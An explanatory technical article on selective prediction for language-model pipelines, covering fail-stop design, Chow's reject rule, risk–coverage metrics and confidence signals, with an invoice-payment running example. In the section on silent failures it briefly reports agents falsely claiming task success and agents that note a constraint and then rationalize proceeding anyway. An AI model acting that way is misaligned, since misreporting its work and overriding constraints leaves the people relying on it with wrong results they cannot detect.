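# Selective prediction and abstention: turning silent model errors into explicit refusals

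## Fail-stop components and silent model errors

Selective prediction is a machine learning technique that lets a model decline to answer. A rule called the gate either passes each output on or replaces it with an explicit refusal, called an abstention. Developers usually add a gate because a model's wrong answers look just like its right ones, so the program that reads them cannot treat them differently.

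Suppose a system pays a company's invoices. A supplier bills 10,000 euros plus 2,000 in tax, but the step that reads the amount due returns 10,000. The next step compares this with the purchase order, which lists prices before tax, and finds a match. Another step pays the 10,000, and the last one marks the invoice as settled. The three later steps all worked as designed, but the company still owes 2,000 euros and its books show that it owes nothing. If the reading step had returned "no reliable answer", there would have been no amount to compare, and the invoice would have waited for someone to look at it.

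The mistake is realistic. *Invoice Information Extraction* (2025) evaluated an automatic extraction tool and found that it got 94% of invoice fields right. At that rate, an invoice with ten fields has 0.6 wrong values on average.

Systems like this increasingly run on language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text in response to text. A pipeline is a fixed series of steps, each working from the output of the one before. In an agent, which is less rigid, software runs the model in a loop, lets it call tools such as a search engine or a payment service, and feeds the results back to it. In both, other software reads most of what the model produces, and it processes an odd number like any other. A silent failure is a wrong output that has the same form as a correct one and comes with no error signal.

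The share of failures that are silent depends heavily on what one counts. In tests with *MAESTRO* (2026), an evaluation suite for multi-agent systems, about 75% of failures were silent. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) found only 20.7%, but it studied faults in the messages between agents, including messages that never arrive, and counted only failures with complete detection records. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested agents on AppWorld, a set of personal-app tasks whose databases show what really happened, and found that false claims of success made up 75.8% of failures among agent designs that explicitly signal completion.

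### The fail-stop processor

Hardware engineers faced a version of this problem long before language models. A faulty processor may keep running and write incorrect data that other machines then act on. *Fail-Stop Processors* (Schlichting and Schneider, 1983) proposed building systems around a processor with fail-stop behaviour, meaning that it halts on any internal failure before the effects become visible.

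Schneider's *Byzantine Generals in Action* (1984) splits the idea of a fail-stop processor into three properties. The processor halts instead of making a wrong change that others could see. Any other processor can detect that it has halted. Part of its storage stays readable after the failure, so another processor can take over its task.

To get these properties from ordinary machines, Schneider used replication. To protect against a single fault, his design runs the same program on two processors and keeps a copy of the storage on each of three others. Whenever the program writes a result, the storage processors compare the requests from its two copies. If the requests are identical, the write goes through. If they differ or one is missing, the storage processors set a variable named "failed" to true, make no further changes, and signal both copies of the program to halt. Any other machine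 can read that variable and the last good state. Comparing two copies can reveal a fault, but not which copy is wrong. In general, detecting up to *k* faults takes *k* + 1 copies of the program, while getting the correct result by majority vote takes 2*k* + 1.

Even this is an approximation, because enough simultaneous faults could disable the error detection itself, and no finite amount of hardware rules that out. Schneider also remarked that most real processors were not even good approximations of fail-stop ones, so fail-stop was a matter of degree from the start.

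*Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (Gray, 1985) explains how fail-fast modules, which either work properly or signal failure and stop, reduce the redundancy a reliable computer needs. The mathematician John von Neumann had earlier calculated that building a reliable machine out of unreliable parts would take about 20,000 copies, but the machines made by Tandem, the fault-tolerant computer maker where Gray worked, needed two. A failure anywhere in von Neumann's model could bring down the whole system, whereas a failure in a Tandem machine stayed inside one module, which signaled it so that a spare could take over. Gray estimated that more than 2,000 Tandem systems had some 50,000 hardware faults over seven months, of which fewer than one in a thousand caused a double failure or interrupted service.

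The same is true of the invoices. If the reading step either gets the amount right or refuses, one backup reader is enough, and it only has to handle the refusals. But if the reading step can return a wrong amount silently, someone has to check every invoice.

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis et al., 2004) defines a fail-silent system as one that produces no output when it fails, and a fail-safe system as one whose failures are all minor, to an acceptable extent. In this vocabulary, a "silent failure" is the absence of output, nearly the opposite of its meaning for language models, and the wrong invoice total would be an unsignaled content failure. Silence would not help the payment system much, since a step that receives no output cannot distinguish a refusal from a slow reply.

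### What a model component needs

A gate that withholds doubtful outputs takes the place of the halt. An experiment in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) shows how much depends on withholding them. Agents had to count catalogue records by querying a service that silently mishandled part of the request and returned a plausible but wrong number. Agents built on seven openly available models gave wrong answers in 74.0% of these runs. The researchers then had the surrounding software check each count with extra queries, since the number of records that meet a condition plus the number that don't must equal the count without the condition.

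When the software only warned the agent that a count had failed this test, 70.1% of answers were still wrong, and 40% of the wrong answers given after a warning mentioned it. Telling agents that "cannot be determined" was an acceptable answer reduced the error rate to 18.2% on average, with a range of 0% to 59% across models. Withholding the number worked best, with only 1.7% of answers wrong.

Schneider's processor stays down after a failure until it passes diagnostics. A gate withholds one output, but the model itself keeps running and moves on to the next invoice.

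A refusal needs a machine-readable status, separate from any possible answer, so that other steps can detect the stop. A sentence declining to answer, placed in the answer field, is not enough, particularly when the next step is also a language model. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes eight weeks of incidents in a continuously running agent system and coins the term "fail-plausible" for its characteristic fault, which is turning an internal error into fluent output that fits the context but is false. Such a system could easily do the same to a refusal written as ordinary text. The failure patterns in *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents know when not to act, include a "half-acknowledgment", in which an agent identifies a constraint and then rationalizes proceeding anyway. Code that scans for hesitant wording might count that as a refusal.

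Many output formats give models no way to refuse. Adding one is necessary, but for many models it is far from sufficient. *PhantomFill* (2026) asked models for information that the evidence did not contain, and varied only the format of the reply. When the format had required fields and no way to decline, GPT-5.5 and all nine open-weight models (models anyone can download) invented an answer every time. When the option "insufficient_evidence" was added, GPT-5.5 chose it every time, but the open-weight models still invented answers in 60 to 100% of trials.

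An empty field is a poor way to signal a refusal, because it usually has another meaning already. In *ExtractBench* (2026), a test of document extraction, a null value marks information that the document does not contain. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026) uses three-valued fields for hospital records, so that later programs can distinguish a feature that the doctor ruled out from one that the note never mentions. A refusal would instead mean that the amount is in the document but the model's reading of it is unreliable. For the invoice, a workable format might have a status field that reads either "answered" or "refused", and an amount field that later steps may use only when the status is "answered".

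Commercial interfaces offer part of this. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* describes a separate refusal string that lets a program distinguish a refusal from output in the requested format. But these are safety refusals, for requests the model should not fulfil, and do not indicate whether an invoice total is right. Providers also mark refusals differently. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark for models that grade other models' work, collects the markers used by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI-compatible services in one list, because code that checks for only one provider's marker would report a refusal rate of zero for all the others.

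The last requirement, that storage survive a failure, here means preserving the task state: the original document, the fields that have already passed the gate, and a record of the actions taken. This state should be kept outside the model's working text, where whoever takes over the case can read it. Without it, the person who takes over a refused invoice has to start from scratch and might pay an invoice that has already been paid.

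### Why a gate can only estimate

The analogy does not hold for error detection. Schneider's method of comparing outputs works because a correct program on a working processor always writes the same thing. If the outputs of two copies differ, at least one copy is faulty. Matching outputs are correct unless both copies have failed in the same way, which is unlikely when they run on separate hardware.

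Two correct answers from a language model can differ in wording, and two copies of the same model share whatever leads it to misread an invoice. Avizienis et al. explain that identical copies protect against physical faults, which occur independently in different machines, but that repeatable design faults require separately designed versions. A model's misreading looks more like a design fault.

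Comparing different models' answers is a weaker remedy than one would hope, because models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions and found that the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 reached 84.3% accuracy, against 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more on their errors, so better models may not make cross-checking any easier.

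Some tasks allow an exact check. An invoice's net amount and tax should add up to its total, so if the reader extracts all three, the sum exposes the 10,000-euro mistake. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026), which describes a checking system for business documents, relies on constraints like this. But if the file also contains an old quotation and the reader takes all three amounts from there, they will still add up. For errors like that, and for the many outputs that can't be checked by arithmetic, the gate has to use a confidence score, a number meant to track how likely the output is to be right, and refuse whatever scores too low. Some wrong outputs will still score high, and some right ones will score low.

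### Assumption coverage and the catch rate

A gated model is thus fail-stop only some of the time, and dependability engineering has a precise way to say how much that matters. Powell (2004), in *Matching Distributed System Models to Reality*, restates a concept from a paper of 1992: assumption coverage, the probability that an assumption about how a system fails holds in the real system. If X is the assumption, then

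Pr(system works) = Pr(system works, given X) × Pr(X) + ε

A designer can prove the first factor on paper. The second is the assumption coverage. The term ε is the chance that the system works even though X is false, which a careful designer would not count on. Leaving ε aside, even a system with a flawless proof is no more likely to work than its assumption is to hold.

In Powell's example, each unit fails about once in five years, a mission lasts ten hours, and *p* is the probability that a failing unit simply stops. If *p* is 0.99, two units designed on the assumption that failures are always stops fail to complete the mission about 4.6 times in a million. Adding a third unit raises this to nearly 7 in a million, because each extra unit is one more that might fail without stopping. Four units designed to tolerate arbitrary behaviour fail about 0.3 times in a million. The cheap redundancy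 Gray described is worthwhile only when *p* is very close to 1.

The counterpart of *p* for a gated model is the catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that the gate turns into refusals. If the catch rate is 75%, a quarter of the model's errors reach the later steps unflagged, however well those steps handle refusals.

### The four outcomes

The model is right or wrong, and the gate accepts or refuses. Suppose a system reads the totals of 1,000 invoices and gets 940 right, and its gate refuses 100 of them:

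| | Gate accepts | Gate refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 885 correct totals delivered | 55 false stops |
| Model wrong | 15 silent failures | 45 errors caught |

The catch rate is 45 out of 60, or 75%. Of the 900 accepted totals, 15 are wrong, an error rate of about 1.7%, compared with 6% for the ungated system. The gated system also abstains on 55 correct totals, and in this example these false stops outnumber the errors caught. According to Avizienis et al., any failure detector can go wrong in the same two ways, by raising a false alarm or by missing a real failure.

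"Coverage" has two meanings. In fault-tolerance engineering, it is the probability that a technique works given that an error has occurred. For a gate, that is the catch rate, 75% here. In selective prediction, coverage is the share of cases the gate accepts, 90% here. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) uses the second meaning and describes a selective predictor by its coverage and its selective risk, which is its error on the cases it accepts. In one test by Dip and colleagues with faults in a quarter of the tasks, their system had a coverage of 67% and a selective risk of 3.3%, compared with a risk of 24.6% with no guard.

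Raising coverage in one sense can lower it in the other. A gate that refuses every invoice has perfect coverage in the engineers' sense, because no error gets past it, but zero coverage in the selective-prediction sense, because it accepts no invoices.

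## The tradeoff between answering more and erring less

The gate in the invoice example refused 100 of 1,000 invoices and still let 15 errors through. A stricter gate would let fewer through, but it would also refuse more invoices that the model had read correctly. How strict to make it depends on how harmful errors are compared with refusals. The number of errors that get through at a given refusal rate depends largely on how well the confidence score ranks right outputs above wrong ones.

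El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, describe a selective predictor as a pair of functions (*f*, *g*). The model is *f*, which turns an input *x* into an output. The gate is *g*, which gives the probability of accepting that output. In most practical systems *g* is simply 1 for "accept" or 0 for "refuse". Two numbers describe how the pair behaves:

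coverage = E[*g*(*x*)]

selective risk = E[loss × *g*(*x*)] / coverage

Here E means the average over the inputs the system receives, and the loss is 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a right one. If a gate refuses every input, its selective risk is undefined because the denominator is zero.

### Chow's rule

The classic rule for how strict a gate should be comes from Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*. Let a wrong answer cost *w*, a refusal cost *a* and a right answer nothing. If an output has probability *p* of being right, accepting it costs (1 − *p*)*w* on average, while refusing it costs *a* whatever the truth. Accepting is cheaper when (1 − *p*)*w* < *a*, which rearranges to

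*p* > 1 − *a*/*w*

If someone needs 2 minutes to read a refused invoice and 40 minutes to sort out a wrong payment, the threshold is 1 − 2/40 = 0.95. If reading a refused invoice took 20 minutes, the threshold would drop to 0.5, and the gate would pass any total that was more likely right than wrong. If handling a refusal takes as long as fixing an error, the threshold is zero and there is no point in having a gate.

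*Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (Song, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses rewards instead of costs to decide when an agent should withhold its answer. The agent answers medical questions by querying a hospital database. A right answer earned 1 point, withholding an answer to an answerable question earned 0, and a wrong answer lost λ points. The confidence threshold is λ/(1 + λ), so penalties of 1, 4 and 9 give thresholds of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. This is equivalent to Chow's rule because, compared with a right answer, a refusal loses 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1 + λ.

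When some errors do more harm than others, the thresholds should differ too. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) assigns each question its own penalty *L* for an error and applies the same penalty *C* to every unnecessary refusal. The model should then answer only when its probability of being correct is at least (*L* − *C*)/(1 + *L*). With *C* at 2, the paper's main setting, that threshold is 0.5 for a question with an error penalty of 5 and 0.94 for one with a penalty of 50. A payment system could likewise set a higher threshold for a 50,000-euro bill than for a 50-euro one, because misreading the larger bill matters more.

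All of this assumes that *p* is correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a paper on pattern recognition, shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best tradeoff when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of output. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) set the penalty at 0 for a right label, 1 for a deferral and 5 for a wrong label, which puts the threshold at 0.8. In seven test conditions with prompted language models, the rule deferred every ticket. Deferring everything may well be right when a model's confidence carries little information about its accuracy, but it makes the model useless to the help desk.

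Song and colleagues saw the same result at their highest penalty. Their estimate of *p* for the GPT-4o agent exceeded 0.9 on only three questions, so the system refused almost everything. This was still the better policy under their scoring. Refusing every question earns 0.03 points per question, because a few questions have no answer in the database, whereas the agent without a gate scored −3.02.

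### Fixing the coverage or the risk instead

The costs of errors and refusals are often hard to state. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) point out that the two may not share a unit. They compare Chow's version of the problem with two others that don't require a cost for refusals. One maximizes coverage subject to a limit on selective risk, say 2%. The other minimizes selective risk subject to a minimum coverage, say 90% because the reviewers can handle only a tenth of the invoices.

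They proved that all three versions have the same kind of solution. Every input has a conditional risk, the expected loss of the model's output on that input, which for right-or-wrong answers is just 1 − *p*. The best gate accepts outputs whose conditional risk is below some cut-off and refuses those above it. Only the cut-off differs between the versions. (For outputs exactly at the cut-off, the gate may have to choose at random to hit its target precisely.)

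At a fixed coverage, a gate minimizes risk by accepting the outputs with the lowest conditional risk. Suppose it instead accepts an invoice with a 20% chance of error and refuses one with a 10% chance. Swapping the two would lower the risk without changing coverage. No such swap can improve a gate that already accepts the lowest-risk outputs.

A 5% limit on risk applies to the average over accepted outputs, so accepting outputs with a conditional risk below 5% leaves room for some above it. The outputs that exceed 5% by the least use up the least room, so to accept as many as possible, the gate should again accept outputs in increasing order of conditional risk until no room is left.

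This means the cut-off for a single case is usually looser than the limit on the average. If half the invoices have a 1% chance of error and the other half 9%, a gate with a 5% limit on the average can accept them all. Someone told that the accepted totals are 95% reliable may be looking at one that is only 91% reliable. The cut-off also depends on the mix of cases, unlike Chow's, which depends only on the costs. If harder invoices arrive, the developer has to estimate a new cut-off from a sample to keep the same 5% limit.

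Error at a fixed coverage and coverage at a fixed error rate can give very different impressions of the same improvement. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared confidence scores for Qwen-7B, a small open-weight model, on a set of school science questions called ARC-Challenge. One score came from the average probability of the words in the answer, the other from asking the model to verify its own answer. Switching to the second lowered the error rate at 80% coverage from 36.9% to 27.1%, a gain that looks moderate. But coverage at a 10% error rate rose from 0.9% to 46.3% of questions.

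### Ten answers by hand

Suppose a model gives ten answers. In order of falling confidence, they are right, right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right, wrong, wrong.

A gate that accepts the top six of the ten answers has a coverage of 60%. One of the six is wrong, so the selective risk is 1/6, or about 17%. The gate refuses three of the four wrong answers, a catch rate of 3/4. It also refuses one of the six correct answers, the eighth, which counts as a false stop.

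Loosening the cut-off to accept one answer, then two, and so on up to ten gives selective risks of 0, 0, 0, 1/4, 1/5, 1/6, 2/7, 1/4, 1/3 and 2/5. The risk–coverage curve plots these values against coverage. It stays at zero up to 30% coverage, rises to 25% when the fourth answer is wrong, and falls to 17% after two more correct answers. It then rises to 29% at 70% coverage, falls to 25% at 80%, and ends at 40%, the model's error rate with no cut-off. Loosening the cut-off doesn't always increase risk, since accepting six answers gives higher coverage and lower risk than accepting four.

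The best point on this curve depends on the penalties for refusals and errors. If a refusal has a penalty of 2 and an error 40, the lowest total in hindsight is 14, from accepting the top three and refusing the other seven. Accepting six would mean four refusals and one error, for a total of 48. If the penalty for an error were only 5, accepting six would give the lowest total, 13.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) combines coverage and selective risk in one formula. If τ is Chow's threshold and the loss from one error is the unit, the benefit per question over refusing everything is coverage × (1 − selective risk − τ). A gate is therefore better than refusing everything only if its accepted answers are right more often than τ. At a threshold of 0.95, the top six answers fail this test because only 83% of them are right. Accepting them gives a total loss of 48, compared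 with 20 for refusing all ten questions.

Researchers often reduce the curve to one number, the area under it (AURC). For a finite set of answers, *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) computes this as the mean selective risk over all the cut-offs, which is 0.189 here. Lower is better. Even a perfect ordering, with all six right answers first, would score 0.113 rather than zero, because any gate that accepts more than six answers has to accept wrong ones. If the confidence score were random, the expected risk at every cut-off, and therefore the expected area, would be 0.4. The example's 0.189 is about three-quarters of the way from the random score of 0.4 to the perfect score of 0.113.

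### From selective risk to the catch rate

Selective risk describes only the outputs that get through. How nearly fail-stop a gated model is depends on the catch rate. The two are easy to connect. Coverage times selective risk is the share of all cases that end as silent failures, and the base error rate is the share of all cases that the model gets wrong, so

catch rate = 1 − (coverage × selective risk) / base error rate

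For the top six answers this gives 1 − (0.6 × 1/6)/0.4 = 0.75, the same as counting them.

A gate can have a low selective risk and still catch few errors. Suppose a model is wrong 1% of the time, and a gate accepts 95% of its outputs at a selective risk of 0.8%. The formula gives a catch rate of 1 − (0.95 × 0.008)/0.01, or 24%, so about three in four errors still get through. The gate in the ten-answer example has a selective risk about twenty times as high, but it catches three times as large a share of the errors.

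The less accurate model's higher catch rate doesn't make it the better system, because it fails silently in 10% of cases, against 0.76% for the accurate model. The catch rate matters most when the design around the model assumes that it will stop when it fails instead of giving a wrong answer, as in Powell's calculation for redundant units. If each undetected error simply adds to the harm, the number of undetected errors matters more.

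The formula also works on published results that give only coverage and accuracy. In one of the tests by Song and colleagues, an agent built on GPT-4o-mini answered 84% of 2,101 questions without a gate, and 48% of those answers were right. That left wrong answers to about 44% of all the questions. The last two columns here follow from the first three:

| Threshold | Coverage | Accuracy of delivered answers | Catch rate | Share of right answers withheld |
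|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 84% | 48% | – | – |
| 0.5 | 38% | 73% | 77% | 31% |
| 0.8 | 17% | 86% | 95% | 64% |
| 0.9 | 3% | 95% | over 99% | 93% |

This agent can reach a 99% catch rate, the level in Powell's example, only by withholding almost all of its right answers.

### What the area hides

Franc and colleagues interpret the area as the expected selective risk when the target coverage is picked at random, which nobody does in practice. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) warns that a gate can have the better area because it does best at coverages of 50 to 70%, yet do worse at the 80% someone needs.

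The area also depends on where the curve stops. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026), an attempt to reproduce an earlier result, computed the area both over the full curve and only up to 73.7% coverage. For a Llama 3.1 model on school maths problems, the signal being tested beat all the low-compute alternatives only on the shortened curve.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) raise a more basic objection in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*: the area gives too much weight to errors at the top of the ranking. An error raises the selective risk at every cut-off that lets it through, most of all at the strict ones, where few other answers dilute it. In the ten-answer example, the error in fourth place contributes 0.110 of the 0.189. If it moved up to first place, the area would roughly double, to 0.372, even though a gate at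 60% coverage would have the same selective risk and catch rate. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) gives the weight as −ln(1 − *G*), where *G* is an answer's position in the confidence ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, so the weight grows without limit as *G* approaches 1.

This can reverse a comparison. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, Traub and colleagues found that one method scored worse on the area than another, even though it was better both at classifying the pictures and at ranking its answers. Of its 446 errors, a few made with high confidence were enough to spoil its score. The pictures behind those few errors were ambiguous or mislabelled, so the area was partly measuring labelling mistakes.

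Their replacement, called AUGRC, averages coverage × selective risk instead of selective risk alone. That product is the rate of silent failures, the same quantity as in the catch-rate formula. For right-or-wrong answers the new area depends only on the model's accuracy and on AUROC, the chance that a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong one:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + ½ (1 − accuracy)²

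In the ten-answer example, 20 of the 24 possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer are in the correct order, so AUROC is 0.833 and the new area is 0.12. Moving the fourth-place error to the top raises the new area only to 0.15. When Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, switching to the new measure changed the top three on five of the datasets.

Neither measure, as people usually compute it, accounts for the severity of errors. Lei and colleagues prove that two systems have the same AURC if their answers, ranked by confidence, form the same sequence of right and wrong, even if a high-confidence error is disastrous in one system and trivial in the other. They also give a condition under which AURC ranks two systems in the opposite order from a measure that accounts for severity.

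Models that learn in training when to refuse have no threshold to vary, so each gives a single point instead of a curve of risk against coverage. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares such a model with a gated one by setting the gate to the same coverage and measuring the risk of each. Comparing gates at the same coverage is also useful for anyone who knows how many refusals their reviewers can handle.

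### When zero error is possible

The curve in the ten-answer example reaches zero risk at its strict end, but that doesn't guarantee zero risk on new cases. El-Yaniv and Wiener asked when a gate can guarantee zero error on new cases and still answer some of them. They assume a task without noise, in which some rule from a known class gives the right output for every input, but the learner doesn't know which one. The learner eliminates every rule that gets a training example wrong, and the predictor then answers only where all the remaining rules agree.

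A strategy that answers only where all the remaining rules agree can never be wrong, because the true rule is one of them. No other strategy with the same guarantee can answer more cases, because it would have to answer some where two remaining rules disagree, and either rule could be the true one.

How many cases the predictor answers depends on the class of rules. If the class contains |*F*| rules and the learner has *m* examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

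coverage ≥ 1 − (|*F*| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / *m*

With 100 rules and 1,000 examples, the predictor has a 95% chance of answering at least 92.8% of cases, and it makes no errors on the cases it answers. With a million rules, it isn't guaranteed to answer any cases until there are almost 700,000 examples.

For infinite classes there is no general guarantee of coverage, even when the rules are very simple. El-Yaniv and Wiener's counterexample uses straight lines to separate two groups of points, which lie on two arcs that bulge towards each other. Between any two neighbouring examples on an arc, some line consistent with the examples could still cut off the bulge. These lines therefore disagree on every stretch of both arcs, and coverage is zero however many examples the learner has. If the points instead come from a finite mixture of bell-shaped clusters, linear rules can achieve zero error with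 guaranteed coverage. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) later improved such coverage guarantees, typically by at least a logarithmic factor.

When a task is noisy, even the best rule makes mistakes. In *Agnostic Selective Classification*, Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011) therefore settle for a predictor that does as well as the best rule in the class. Under certain conditions, the share of cases it has to refuse shrinks with more training examples.

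Answering only where all the rules agree is much like Schneider's method of comparing copies of a program. It is safe because one of the rules is known to be the true one, but we have no assurance that a panel of language models includes one that is always right.

### What holds the curve back

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) measures how far a gate falls short of a perfect ordering. If a model is right 60% of the time, a perfect gate makes no errors up to 60% coverage, and beyond that its accuracy is 0.6 divided by the coverage. The gate in the ten-answer example has a selective risk of 1/6 at 60% coverage, so its gap there is 1/6. At 80% coverage the gap is zero because the gate has accepted all six right answers. The average gap over the whole curve is the difference between the two areas, 0.189 − 0.113 = 0.076.

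They trace the gap to five sources. The first is noise in the task. If a smudged digit could be a 3 or an 8, even an ideal reader has to guess. Second, the model may be too weak to learn what the input shows. Third, the confidence score may rank likely errors above likely right answers. Fourth, a small test sample adds random variation. The fifth source combines imperfect training with changes in the inputs.

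No confidence score can predict which answers noise will make wrong. Suppose every invoice total had a 10% chance of being wrong, and nothing in the input indicated which ones were. The best possible score would be 0.9 for every invoice. That score would be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which invoices to answer, because the selective risk would be 10% at any coverage. With Chow's threshold at 0.95, the gate would refuse every invoice.

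Ranking errors are easier to reduce, but recalibrating the score often does little to reduce them. If a developer corrects an overconfident model by mapping 0.99 to 0.9 and 0.9 to 0.7, the order of the outputs stays the same. The gate then accepts the same outputs at every coverage, so the curve doesn't change. The correction still matters for Chow's rule, which compares the score itself with 1 − *a*/*w*, but accepting the highest-scoring 90% of outputs requires only their order.

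Temperature scaling is a common recalibration method that can change the ranking slightly. In Rabanser and Papernot's tests on images, it made the confidence scores more accurate but left the gap about as large as before. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks changed the ranking more and reduced the gap the most.

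## Confidence signals and how well they separate right from wrong

A gate compares a confidence score with a threshold, but a language model's answer doesn't come with a score, so developers must create one. They can use the probabilities the model gave to its own words, ask the model how sure it is, check whether it gives the same answer again, read the numbers inside the network, or have a separate program judge the answer. In one test that required 95% accuracy on accepted answers, a gate could accept 62% of a model's answers with the best score and none with the worst.

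### The probability of the words

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, so the cheapest confidence score is an average over the tokens it wrote:

score = exp((ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*)

Here *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities of the answer's *n* tokens. This score is usually called token log-probability because it averages logarithms. It needs almost no extra computation, but it requires the token probabilities, which *ConfidenceBench* (2026) notes are often unavailable for the leading commercial models.

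Token probabilities measure how likely a text is, which can depend on things unrelated to whether it is true. Suppose the invoice reader writes a sentence of 20 tokens. One digit of the amount is doubtful, with a probability of 0.3, and the other 19 tokens have 0.99 each because they are routine wording or easy digits. The geometric mean over the whole sentence is 0.93, which looks safe. Over the three tokens of the amount alone it is 0.66, and the lowest single value is 0.3.

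The probability of a text can also be much lower than the probability of its content. Suppose a model splits 90% of its probability equally between "12,000 euros", "€12,000.00" and "twelve thousand euros", which all give the right total. Each text then has a probability of only 30%, although the total they share has a probability of 90%.

Developers can reduce the first problem by scoring only the tokens that contain the answer. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) had a small model reply in a fixed format with a short answer field and a longer explanation. Token log-probability had an AUROC of 0.80 when averaged over the answer field, but only 0.64 when averaged over the whole output, four-fifths of which was formatting and explanation.

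Confidence can also be measured by the lowest token probability in an answer instead of the average. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, tested how well this signal predicted which maths problems the small open-weight model Qwen3-4B could solve. Using a single answer, it scored 0.76, where 1 is perfect. This was about as good as methods that compared five answers, which scored 0.75 and 0.78.

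Even the probabilities of the relevant tokens can be misleading. A model that has picked the wrong line of an invoice can easily copy the digits from that line, and may assign high probabilities to all of them.

### Asking the model

The simplest way to get a confidence score from any model, open or closed, is to ask for one. This takes a few extra tokens, but the score may depend more on the model's learned patterns of phrasing than on its knowledge.

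In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked five small Qwen2.5 models for their confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice between answering and passing, where a right answer scored 1 point, a wrong one −2 and a pass 0. The three formats barely correlated (the highest of the three coefficients was 0.25), although they should roughly agree if each model had a stable level of confidence in each answer.

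The model's stated confidence was also usually high, at 90 or above in 13,121 of 15,000 replies. The model then passed on 27% of those questions, although under that scoring passing only makes sense when the chance of being right is below two-thirds.

Better prompts help somewhat. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, compared 24 methods that need only a model's text output. Asking for a single confidence number after some reasoning gave an average AUROC of 0.72 on open-ended questions. Asking for several candidate answers, with probabilities that had to sum to 1, raised it to 0.77, perhaps because the model then had to compare alternatives. Converting phrases like "I am not very sure" into numbers did worst, at 0.70.

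A related method, P(True), shows the model its own answer and asks whether it is correct. As *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) describes it, the score comes from the probabilities of the first token of the reply:

P(True) = *p*(Yes) / (*p*(Yes) + *p*(No))

This avoids the problem of many wordings, since the verdict is always one of two tokens, and it gives a fine-grained score instead of a round number. It requires one more pass through the model and, again, access to token probabilities. A check of this kind sharply raised Qwen-7B's coverage in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* But the same model writes and checks the answer, so it may misread the invoice the same way twice.

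### Agreement among samples

Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so asking the same question again can give a different answer. If a model is asked for an invoice total five times and gives the same answer each time, that answer is more likely to be right than if it had given three different totals. The simplest agreement score, called self-consistency, is the share of answers that match the most common one.

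For free text, a program first has to decide which answers agree. Semantic entropy does this by meaning, in three steps. The system samples several answers. It then sorts them into groups, putting two answers together if each implies the other, which a second, smaller language model usually decides. Finally it computes

semantic entropy = −Σ *p* ln *p*

where *p* is each group's share of the samples. Suppose three of five answers give 12,000 euros in three different wordings, and two give 10,000 euros in two more. Counted as strings, all five differ, and the entropy is ln 5, or 1.61, the highest possible value. Counted by meaning, the groups have shares of 0.6 and 0.4, and the entropy is 0.67. If all five gave the same amount, it would be zero.

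The sorting step has to be strict, because two answers that differ only in a date or an amount are very similar, but at most one of them is right. In Wang and Zhang's tests, methods that checked whether answers imply or contradict each other generally ranked answers better than methods that measured how similar the answers are.

Sampling five answers takes about five times as much compute as sampling one. This is a particular problem with reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, allowed up to 60,000 tokens per sample.

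Agreement also fails when a model makes the same mistake every time. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, call such answers "confidently wrong". When they tested Qwen3-4B on trivia questions, semantic entropy was almost exactly zero for a large share of the questions, and no entropy threshold can separate the right answers in this group from the wrong ones. On biomedical questions, entropy-based gates could get the error rate of Ministral, an 8-billion-parameter model, below 15% only by refusing nearly every question.

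### Probes on hidden states

As a model processes text, each layer of the network turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that predicts from such a list whether the answer is right. The usual kind multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum to a probability:

score = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*)

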